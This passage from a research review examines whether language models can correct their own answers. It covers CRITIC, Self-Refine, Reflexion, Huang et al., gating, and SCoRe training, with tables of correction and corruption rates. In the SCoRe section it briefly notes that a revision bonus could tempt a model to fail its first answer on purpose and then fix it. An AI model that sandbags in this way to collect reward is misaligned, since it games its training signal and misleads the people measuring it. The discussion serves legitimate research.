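Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial. Their results strongly support this for factual questions and toxicity, but much less so for mathematics. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it. On TabMWP, it gained 14 points with the interpreter and 12 without it. The older model, however, gained 2.1 points on GSM8K with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it.

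The interpreter added so little because most wrong programs ran without errors. Of 363 wrong first programs on GSM8K, only 21 failed with a syntax or runtime error. Another 61 returned an unreasonable value, such as a negative number of objects. The other 281 ran normally and returned a believable wrong number because the model had misread the question or left out a condition, so a successful run is weak evidence that a program answers the question. CRITIC corrected 57.4% of the programs with unreasonable outputs but only 26.7% of those with hidden reasoning errors. Over the whole test set, it fixed 32.2% of wrong programs and broke 4.3% of right ones.

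The controls without tools also differed from task to task. For mathematics, the researchers deleted the interpreter's output from the prompt. For toxicity, the model estimated the scores itself. For factual questions, they left the prompt unchanged and had the model generate the search results as well as the queries. That control is harsher than asking a model to reconsider, because it fills the context with evidence the model made up. This may explain some of the gap between the results with and without search.

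In a separate experiment, Gou and colleagues tested only the verdicts by asking ChatGPT whether its own answers were true. On HotpotQA, its judgement was right 54.0% of the time without search and 76.5% with CRITIC's search. On TriviaQA, the unaided model (83.8%) did worse than a rule that approves every answer (86.4%), while CRITIC reached 88.2%. Larger models can judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions, but this ability did not carry over well to the open questions in this experiment.

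The researchers compared CRITIC's search-based confidence scores with how often 20 fresh samples agreed with the first answer. They evaluated both methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The two methods tied at 0.831 on HotpotQA, and CRITIC was ahead on the other two benchmarks.

The model can write a bad critique even when it has good evidence. One clumsily worded HotpotQA question asks in what city the Tennessee Volunteers football team's conference is based. The model first answered Birmingham, which was correct, and a search confirmed that the Southeastern Conference has its headquarters there. But in its critique, the model rejected Birmingham as the answer to a different question. It then changed its answer to Knoxville, where the team plays.

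In a hand-labelled sample, hallucination accounted for 36% of the errors in chain-of-thought answers and 7% of the errors that remained after CRITIC. The share of refusals rose from 2% to 12%. In one example, the model was asked how many of the 23 track and field titles Americans won at the 1904 Olympics. It first answered 22, but the benchmark's answer is 21. After several fruitless searches, it changed its answer to say that it did not know. Both replies score zero on exact match, although the second is more useful to a reader.

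### Problems with the evidence

The toxicity result is partly circular because Perspective API guided the revisions, determined when they stopped and scored the outcome. The fall from 0.192 to 0.040 shows that the loop can lower Perspective scores, but it is weaker evidence that people would find the text less offensive.

In one failed case, a sentence about the Darwin Awards ended with "a fellow in Belgium was killed" and had a toxicity score of 0.339. A revision changed the ending to "was down it", which made no sense, but the score fell to 0.255 and the researchers' log listed the toxicity as reduced. The next revision scored 0.629. Such damage was probably not typical, since perplexity, a measure of fluency on which lower is better, rose only from 14.54 to 15.66 for ChatGPT. Several of the trained systems in the comparison had also learned from Perspective scores, so CRITIC had no special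 advantage over them.

Researchers will be unable to repeat this experiment with the same tool after December 31, 2026, when Perspective API will close, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

CRITIC lowered the score in only one of its 14 comparisons. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003's score fell by 3.3 points, whether or not it used the interpreter. When Gou and colleagues used the answer key to restrict revision to wrong programs, the score rose from 84.0% to 91.0%. The model could fix many of its errors, but without the key it broke more correct programs than it fixed wrong ones.

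Newer models are also more accurate before any correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) applied CRITIC to Meta's LLaMA 3.1 70B. Accuracy rose from 81.28% to 85.57% on HotpotQA and from 90.63% to 95.24% on GSM8K. Chain-of-thought prompting alone, in which the model writes out its reasoning once, did slightly better on both, with 86.13% and 95.92%.

### What a critique adds to a pass-or-fail signal

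Gou and colleagues argue that a critique can do more than mark an answer as wrong, because it can also supply evidence and suggest a repair. To test this, they compared CRITIC with rejection sampling, which generates new answers from scratch. CRITIC used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, and rejection sampling used it to keep the highest-scoring sample.

CRITIC scored higher on average than rejection sampling with both OpenAI models. With ChatGPT, it scored higher on AmbigNQ (69.6% to 60.9%) and HotpotQA (44.3% to 42.0%) but lower on TriviaQA (80.9% to 82.0%). With the three sizes of LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta model, rejection sampling scored higher in five of nine comparisons. Both methods used an answer key that would not be available in practice, so these results do not establish which is the better choice without one.

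These results fit a simple account of when a critique is useful. If each of n independent attempts is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a perfect selector will pick a right one if it exists. When the model does not know the fact, as with the Hertfordshire fire chief, p is near zero and more attempts hardly help, but a critique that contains a search result can raise p sharply. TriviaQA asks for facts that models have often memorised, which may be why resampling did well there. HotpotQA fits the account less well, because LLaMA-2 started with low scores on it and still did better with resampling.

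Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of each component by giving Self-Debug increasingly detailed feedback. They used TransCoder, a set of C++ functions to translate into Python, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Codex is an OpenAI model for code.

| Feedback | TransCoder, Codex (%) | TransCoder, GPT-4 (%) | MBPP, Codex (%) | MBPP, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
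| Right or wrong | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |

In three of the four columns, most of the gain came from telling the model only that its program was wrong. The exception was GPT-4 on TransCoder, which gained 3.6 points from that signal and another 7.9 from seeing which test had failed and how. Once the model had the test results, its own explanation of the code added little. The TransCoder figures are somewhat inflated because the same ten tests triggered the revisions and graded them, whereas on MBPP the model saw only one of the three tests.

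Explaining the program could matter more when the model did not run the code. In that setting, Codex's accuracy on MBPP fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it only judged its program right or wrong, but rose to 64.4% when it explained the program first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from the extra explanation in this setting. Chen and colleagues found both models overconfident in their first programs.

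For open-ended writing, the content of the feedback made a larger difference. Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback, such as advice to avoid repeated calculations inside a loop, with general feedback, such as advice to make the code more efficient. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and zero with none. On code optimisation, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

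Most failures also came from the critic. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 unsuccessful cases from code optimisation and mathematics. In 61% of them, the critique proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it put the error in the wrong place. In the other 6%, the reviser mishandled good feedback.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found that adding an explicit critique before each revision helped in most settings, especially for a weak model. Scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on the MATH500 benchmark and from 27.5% to 32.5% on AMC competition problems. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 2.5 points on AMC.

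Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of running tests and writing reflections, separately and together, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one pass. With tests but no written reflection, it still solved 60%, because it saw the failures but did not produce working fixes. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. With both, it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern suggests that a critique needs to be based on a reliable judgment of whether the answer is correct.

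In Reflexion, the model wrote its own tests, so their reliability varied. On HumanEval, a benchmark of Python functions, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On the Python problems in MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong. The loop stopped once a program passed, so these errors went uncorrected, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, three points below GPT-4's single-pass score.

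## Late 2023 to 2026: when revision helps and when it harms

Most of the loops of early 2023 used some outside signal, such as a search result, a failed test or an answer key. In Reflexion's Rust experiment, GPT-4 kept editing programs that already worked when it had no such signal. Late in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested revision with no outside signal and found that it usually made answers worse. Much of the later research is about when that result holds.

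### Revision without new evidence

As in Self-Refine, the model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again. Huang and colleagues allowed two rounds of revision and also ran the loop with oracle feedback from the answer key. GPT-3.5 answered every question in the two sets below, and the other models answered random samples of 200 questions. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

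| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) | With oracle feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |

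Without the answer key, every model ended with a lower score than it started with, though some of the drops were small. GPT-4, for example, had eight fewer correct answers on GSM8K after the first round of revision. Random sampling of answers cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 ran without it and still got worse.

Two GSM8K problems show how the same review prompt can help or harm. In one, Christina invites 16 friends, needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, and pays $2 a bag. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In the other, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but on review it flagged a nonexistent mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one.

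The prompt in both cases told the model to find problems with its answer, whether or not there were any. For GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, the researchers also tried three wordings that were more neutral. All three lowered accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by as little as half a point, which is one question, while Llama-2's fell by at least 20 points with every wording.

### Objections to earlier comparisons

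Huang and colleagues raised three objections to earlier reports of success, including their use of oracle feedback. On a multiple-choice test, this feedback can help even without any reasoning, because each rejected answer leaves fewer options. This may explain part of GPT-3.5's rise to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

Huang and colleagues also objected to comparisons between methods that call the model different numbers of times. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. With three copies and two rounds of debate, GPT-3.5 generated nine responses per GSM8K problem and scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. A self-consistency vote scored 88.2% with nine samples and 82.5% with three. They conclude that debate is closer to voting than to correction, except that the model chooses the final answer instead of the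 answers being counted.

The third objection was that some gains from revision came from clearer instructions in the feedback prompt, which could have been in the first prompt. One task in the Self-Refine experiments was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make this requirement clear, but the feedback prompt included a question about which concepts were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, coverage on the first attempt rose to 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

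### Finding an error and fixing it

According to Huang and colleagues, the underlying problem is that models cannot reliably judge their own reasoning. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by separating finding mistakes from correcting them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, annotators without special expertise marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. A program marked most of the chains for the fifth task.

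Models had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time. Checking each step separately found more mistakes but also raised more false alarms on chains with no mistakes, probably because each extra check is another chance to report an error.

For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The model kept everything before that step, generated a different version of the step, and continued from there. On the object-tracking task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, while restarting from a random step corrected 20.4%. It also spoiled 6.7% of the answers that had been right. (A chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so the method sometimes rewrote a successful one.)

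Knowing where the error was clearly helped, although part of the benefit came just from trying again. Whether it would help in practice depends on how often the model is already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same rates of repair and harm would raise a model's accuracy on this task from 50% to 68.6%, but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. The rate at which revision made right answers wrong is a rough estimate, since it rests on only 45 right answers.

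### Counting corrections and corruptions

That calculation works for any kind of revision. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first. Revision corrects a share c of the wrong ones (the correction rate) and spoils a share γ of the right ones (the corruption rate). The new accuracy is the right answers that survive plus the wrong answers that the model fixes:

p′ = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy:

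p′ − p = (1 − p)c − pγ

This identity holds for any set of answers scored before and after revision. In CRITIC's results on GSM8K, p = 72.5%, c = 32.2% and γ = 4.3%, so the formula gives a gain of 5.7 points, which matches the gain Gou and colleagues reported.

Revision helps when the first term is larger than the second, which means

c > γ × p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 3 when p = 0.75 and 19 when p = 0.95. A reviser that spoils 2% of right answers therefore raises accuracy only if it fixes more than 6% of wrong ones when p = 0.75, or more than 38% when p = 0.95. At 95% accuracy, a reviser that spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

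Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses this accounting to reinterpret GPT-4's drop in accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200 and had 183 after the first round of revision. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, revision fixed between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. The published totals therefore give almost no information about GPT-4's ability to fix errors. The oracle run could not spoil any right answers, so its gain of four means that it fixed exactly four of the nine.

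If c and γ stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after each round is

pₜ₊₁ = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ

It stops changing when pₜ₊₁ = pₜ, which gives the limit

p* = c/(c + γ)

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and its limit, p*, by (1 − c − γ), so accuracy approaches p* from any starting point unless both rates are 0 or both are 1. The break-even condition rearranges to p < p*, so revision raises accuracy only when the model is below its limit. Repeated revision lowers the accuracy of a model that starts above the limit.

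Llama-3.1-70B is an example of the second case. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had the model answer and then reconsider 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. It got 2,921 right at first (89.3%). Revision fixed 122 of the 349 wrong answers and made 159 of the right ones wrong, so c = 35.0% and γ = 5.4%. These rates give a limit of about 86.5%, below the starting accuracy. One round lowered accuracy to 88.2%, and a second at the same rates would lower it to about 87.5%. To break even in the first round, the model would have had to fix 159 of the 349 wrong answers (45.6%).

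Gou and colleagues did not report the two rates for CRITIC with ChatGPT on AmbigNQ, but their oracle run lets us estimate them. Accuracy started at 51.8%. The oracle run revised only wrong answers and reached 69.6%, so c = (69.6 − 51.8)/48.2, or about 37%. The ordinary run reached 62.0%. If it made the same corrections, it lost the other 7.6 points by spoiling right answers, so γ = 7.6/51.8, or about 15%. In a sample of 500 questions, that is 89 answers fixed and 38 spoiled.

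These rates cover a whole run of up to three rounds. Both could be somewhat lower if the ordinary run fixed some answers and then spoiled them again. Still, they show that CRITIC turned some right answers wrong even with search. Its overall accuracy rose because almost half of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started above about 72% accuracy would have become less accurate.

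Assuming constant rates is a simplification, because a model may fix its easy errors first or change its behaviour once its context contains several reviews. On a 2025 benchmark of difficult questions, described below, DeepSeek-R1's corruption rate was about 6% in the first revision and about 43% in the second. The limit is therefore more useful as a summary of one round's effect than as a forecast of the tenth round.

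### Evidence from many models

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision without new evidence lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Overall, it did harm in roughly half the settings, a less negative result than that of Huang and colleagues.

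The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy here. Zhang asked 11 models to reconsider the same BoolQ answers under five prompts, ranging from strong encouragement to keep an answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. Pushing models to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, where revision raised its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. Revision spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, a much higher corruption rate than Llama-3.1-70B had on BoolQ. But the 8B model had so few right answers to begin with that this came to only 44, while revision fixed 381 wrong ones.

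However, a starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for this model on grade-school arithmetic. Zhang warns that the way a program extracts the final answer can change the measured result. Some of these first answers may have contained sound reasoning in a form the program could not read.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect. An answer counts as wrong if the model runs out of tokens before stating it, or copies a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. A second attempt may then count as a correction even though the model's conclusion never changed. They split each change in accuracy into three parts, according to whether the scoring program could read both answers, only the revision, or only the first answer. Only questions with two readable answers can show that the model changed a wrong conclusion to a right one.

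In 12 settings where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, format had larger effects overall than changed answers did. The models ranged from 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Rewriting the prompts so that fewer answers were cut off could turn an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain for the same model and task.

Chen and colleagues then took the models' existing reasoning and forced each model to finish it with a valid answer. Across 14 settings, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on readable answers. This is good evidence that part of what researchers have measured as self-correction is format repair, although forcing an answer is itself a new request to the model, and a gap remained in the two settings with the largest effects. Unlike the larger models, the smallest ones did change many readable answers, often for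 the worse.

### Do better models correct themselves better?

A stronger model makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder to fix through revision. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat initially answered 94.0% correctly but fixed only 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 started at 66.4% and fixed 45 of 168 errors (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku started at 70.4% and fixed 43 of 148 (29.1%).

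Li attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. When the models classified their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps those of the other two models, all three models are old, and nobody checked the error labels by hand. Li also tested revision only on wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure corruption rates and can't show which model would gain from revision.

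One of Li's other tests fits well with the results of Tyen and colleagues. As a hint, each model received its own guess about where its error was. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors instead of five. Although an error's true location is useful, a guessed one can direct the model to the wrong step.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on 1,000 harder problems, from mathematics to essays and bar-exam questions. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise their answers up to four times and stop at any point. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%.

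These results arose because the models turned very few failed answers into passes. High initial accuracy cannot explain them, since at p = 0.3 the multiplier is only 0.43, and a model gains even if its correction rate is half its corruption rate. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 which items it had failed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the checklist before revising but was not told which items it had missed, and it reached 75.8%.

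Lee and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Tyen and colleagues, that models can fix problems but often cannot identify them. However, the checklist also supplied information about the task that the first prompt lacked, so the objection about late instructions applies here too. A fair test would include the checklist in the first prompt and measure how much revision adds. The feedback on failed items was close to oracle feedback, because many items came from reference answers and GPT-4.1 supplied both the feedback and the final grade.

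### Tasks where a model can check its own answer

Some tasks contain everything needed to check an answer. In a Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that unaided revision improved the SAT scores of all five models they tested. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and the Gemini Pro model from 97% to 100%. Revision never changed more than 2.1% of all items from right to wrong.

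Results were more mixed where answers were harder to check. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all items but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 13.25%. All five models improved on the open-ended part. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers to each of the benchmark's tasks could be checked. Tasks rated easier to check tended to have larger average gains from revision (ρ = 0.65), as the researchers had expected.

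A higher score after revision does not always mean that a model recognised its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Mistral Large initially answered only 9.5% correctly. Revision made about 63% of those right answers wrong and corrected about 10% of the wrong ones. The score still rose to 12.5%, because the model had started with over nine times as many wrong answers as right ones. The rise was not statistically significant, and guessing again might have done as well.

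### The newest models

The most recent evidence comes from *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models' judgement about computer simulations. The models chose among four designs for a system that serves language models to users. They could read files from a simulator with a planted flaw, such as ignoring competition for a network connection. The problems came in pairs, with one where the simulator recommended the right design despite its flaw and one where the flaw made it recommend the wrong design. A model that always trusted or always rejected the simulator could therefore solve at most half the problems.

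After making a first choice, the model had to review it and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. The table shows the effect of this review across 174 attempts per model (three attempts at each of 58 problems), with rates calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Right before review | Errors corrected (c) | Right choices spoiled (γ) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
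| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 1 of 153 (0.7%) | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 of 37 (37.8%) | 1 of 137 (0.7%) | 150 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 21 of 79 (26.6%) | 2 of 95 (2.1%) | 114 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 of 85 (36.5%) | 10 of 89 (11.2%) | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 15 of 89 (16.9%) | 91 |

The strongest model had the highest correction rate here, the opposite of Li's pattern. GPT-6 Astra started at 88% accuracy and still improved, mainly because it changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. A model that started at 88% but revised as GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo did in 2023 would probably have lost accuracy.

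GPT-5.6 Terra made almost as many changes as GPT-5.6 Sol but had a net gain of only two correct choices. All 17 of its corrections were on problems where the simulator was wrong, and all 15 of its new errors were on problems where the simulator was right. The review made the model more likely to reject the simulator's results overall, but hardly better at identifying which results were wrong.

These results do not isolate intrinsic self-correction, because the models could open files during the review that they had skipped earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed part of the code in only 4% of its first turns but in 80% of the full conversations. The review prompt also directed the models' attention to the simulator's limitations. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra reading and computation. Still, the low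 corruption rates of the GPT-6 models suggest that the losses of 2023 are not a permanent feature of language models. Developers have also trained models specifically to correct themselves, which changes both rates.

### Revising only some answers

If a system could tell which answers were likely to be wrong, it could revise those and leave the rest alone. Suppose that a gate sends a share a of the wrong answers and a share b of the right answers to the reviser. The change in accuracy becomes

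p′ − p = (1 − p)ac − pbγ

where c and γ are now the rates among the answers that the gate selects. The system gains when a/b is greater than pγ/((1 − p)c). An oracle is a gate with a = 1 and b = 0. A gate that selects right and wrong answers equally often has a/b = 1, so it changes the size of the gain or loss but not its direction.

Zhang trained gates to decide whether to revise an answer, using signals available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gated system reached 86.0%. But gates also blocked useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Zhang also had a selector choose between the gate, always revising and never revising for each model and task. The selected option scored lower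 than the first answers in 10 of 82 settings. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questit had not been trained on.

Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic in their study of format repair. After removing the effects of format, they found only one setting where a confidence gate looked even marginally worthwhile. The smallest models made plenty of errors, but their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The larger models' confidence was more informative, but they changed too few answers for a gate to matter.

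A system can also decide whether to revise for a whole group of questions at once. Reitich estimated c and γ for one kind of revision on a set of arithmetic problems and used them to predict its effect on new problems of the same kind. Revision was predicted to lower accuracy at every difficulty level, so the rule never applied it, and accuracy stayed at 84.9% instead of falling to 64.9%. The rates are unreliable for a different mix of problems. In another test, average rates predicted the result to within about one point on the original mix, but missed by about seven points on average when all the problems came from a single difficulty level.

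### Good and bad evidence

External evidence can improve both rates. It raises c when it supplies a missing fact, as the search for Hertfordshire's fire chief did, or shows where the fault is. It lowers γ when it confirms a right answer, so the loop can stop. Good software tests do both, since a failed test exposes an error and a program that passes needs no revision. A confidence gate is meant to lower γ without any new evidence.

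Misleading evidence has the opposite effect on both rates. If a reviser always adopts the answer the evidence suggests, its accuracy after revision equals the accuracy of the evidence. Revision then improves accuracy only if the evidence is right more often than the model's initial answers.

Reitich ran an experiment that comes close to this case. Two small models attempted the same 500 arithmetic problems, then tried each problem again when given the other's worked solution. Alone, Llama 3.2 answered 83.8% correctly and Mistral 34.6%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 80.4% of its errors and changed 5.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 85.2%. With Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 39.5% of its errors but changed 27.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. The two runs used the same procedure and differed mainly in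 the quality of the help.

The same danger appears when a model revises code that already works. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from Mistral, an unreliable second opinion, it broke 100. The experiment could only show harm, because every program was correct at the start.

The simulator experiment by Hwang and colleagues shows a subtler version of the problem, in which the evidence is partly right. With a correct simulator, 12 of the 13 models chose the right design at least 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 37% without a simulator. The researchers also varied which parts of a flawed simulator GPT-5.6 Sol could read. With the code and its settings, it solved 48% of the problems where the simulator's recommendation was wrong. Adding detailed records of the simulated runs,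 which reflected the flaw, lowered that to 10%. On the problems where the recommendation was right, the same records raised its score from 70% to 83%.

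## 2024 to 2026: training models to correct themselves

Most of the loops of 2022 and 2023 did not change the model's weights and relied on a prompt to produce a useful revision. From 2024, researchers trained models to revise, at first without tools and then with a search engine or program interpreter running during training.

### Why imitating corrections falls short

The obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on wrong answers followed by right ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests two versions of this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. In the first, STaR, the model answered many problems and then revised its answers. The researchers fine-tuned it on the cases where a wrong answer became right, and ran the process three times. In the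 second, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right ones for fine-tuning. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave a right answer alone.

The table shows the results on 500 test problems. The review prompt told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the error, "if any". The rates c and γ are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

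| Training (MATH) | First answer right (%) | Revised answer right (%) | Errors corrected, c (%) | Right answers spoiled, γ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

STaR corrected slightly more errors than the untrained model but made more than a third of its right answers wrong. The extra pairs prevented this mainly by discouraging the model from changing its answers. When trained with them, Pair-SFT never changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

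Kumar and colleagues trace these failures to two problems. The first is that fine-tuning changes the mistakes a model makes, while the training examples still contain the old ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. The second problem, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged.

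Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch because the model trains on its own latest attempts. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. But when training rewarded only the revised answer, both the first and revised answers improved, and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so it never has to learn to revise.

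### SCoRe

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) trains the model in two stages to discourage this shortcut. The reward r(y) is 1 if answer y matches the answer key or, for code, passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore uses oracle feedback, but at test time the model must judge without it whether its first answer needs work.

Stage I trains the revision while holding the first answer still. For a problem x, first answer y₀ and revision y₁, it maximises the average value of

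r(y₁) − β₂ · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's first answers have drifted from the original's. The penalty keeps those answers, mistakes included, roughly as they were, so the model can gain reward only by revising well.

Stage II rewards both answers, with a weaker penalty for drift, and adds a bonus to the revision's reward:

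b = α(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), with α = 10

With the bonus, a revision earns 11 points for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −10 for making a right one wrong. This could encourage a model to fail on purpose and then fix the error, which would earn 11 points over the two attempts, compared with 2 for being right twice. However, Kumar and colleagues credited each answer only with its own reward, so a deliberate mistake in the first answer earns no points for that answer.

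In one trace, the problem is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The SCoRe-trained model reduced this to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its revision, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3. The researchers noticed that the model was especially good at fixing errors like this one and tended to write out more steps the second time.

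| Benchmark and method | First answer right (%) | Revised answer right (%) | c (%) | γ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH, untrained with Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval, untrained with Self-Refine | 53.7 | 52.5 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1 | 54.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
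| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 5.7 |

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The untrained model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, while the trained model gained 4.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from eliminating the loss, and the size of that loss depended on the prompt. With Self-Refine, the untrained model lost only one point.

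The researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning to answer only once, which is a tougher baseline. It scored 61.8%, only 2.6 points (13 problems) below SCoRe's revised answers. But SCoRe did well when the researchers held computation equal, as Huang and colleagues had asked. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem added 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each once added 10.5.

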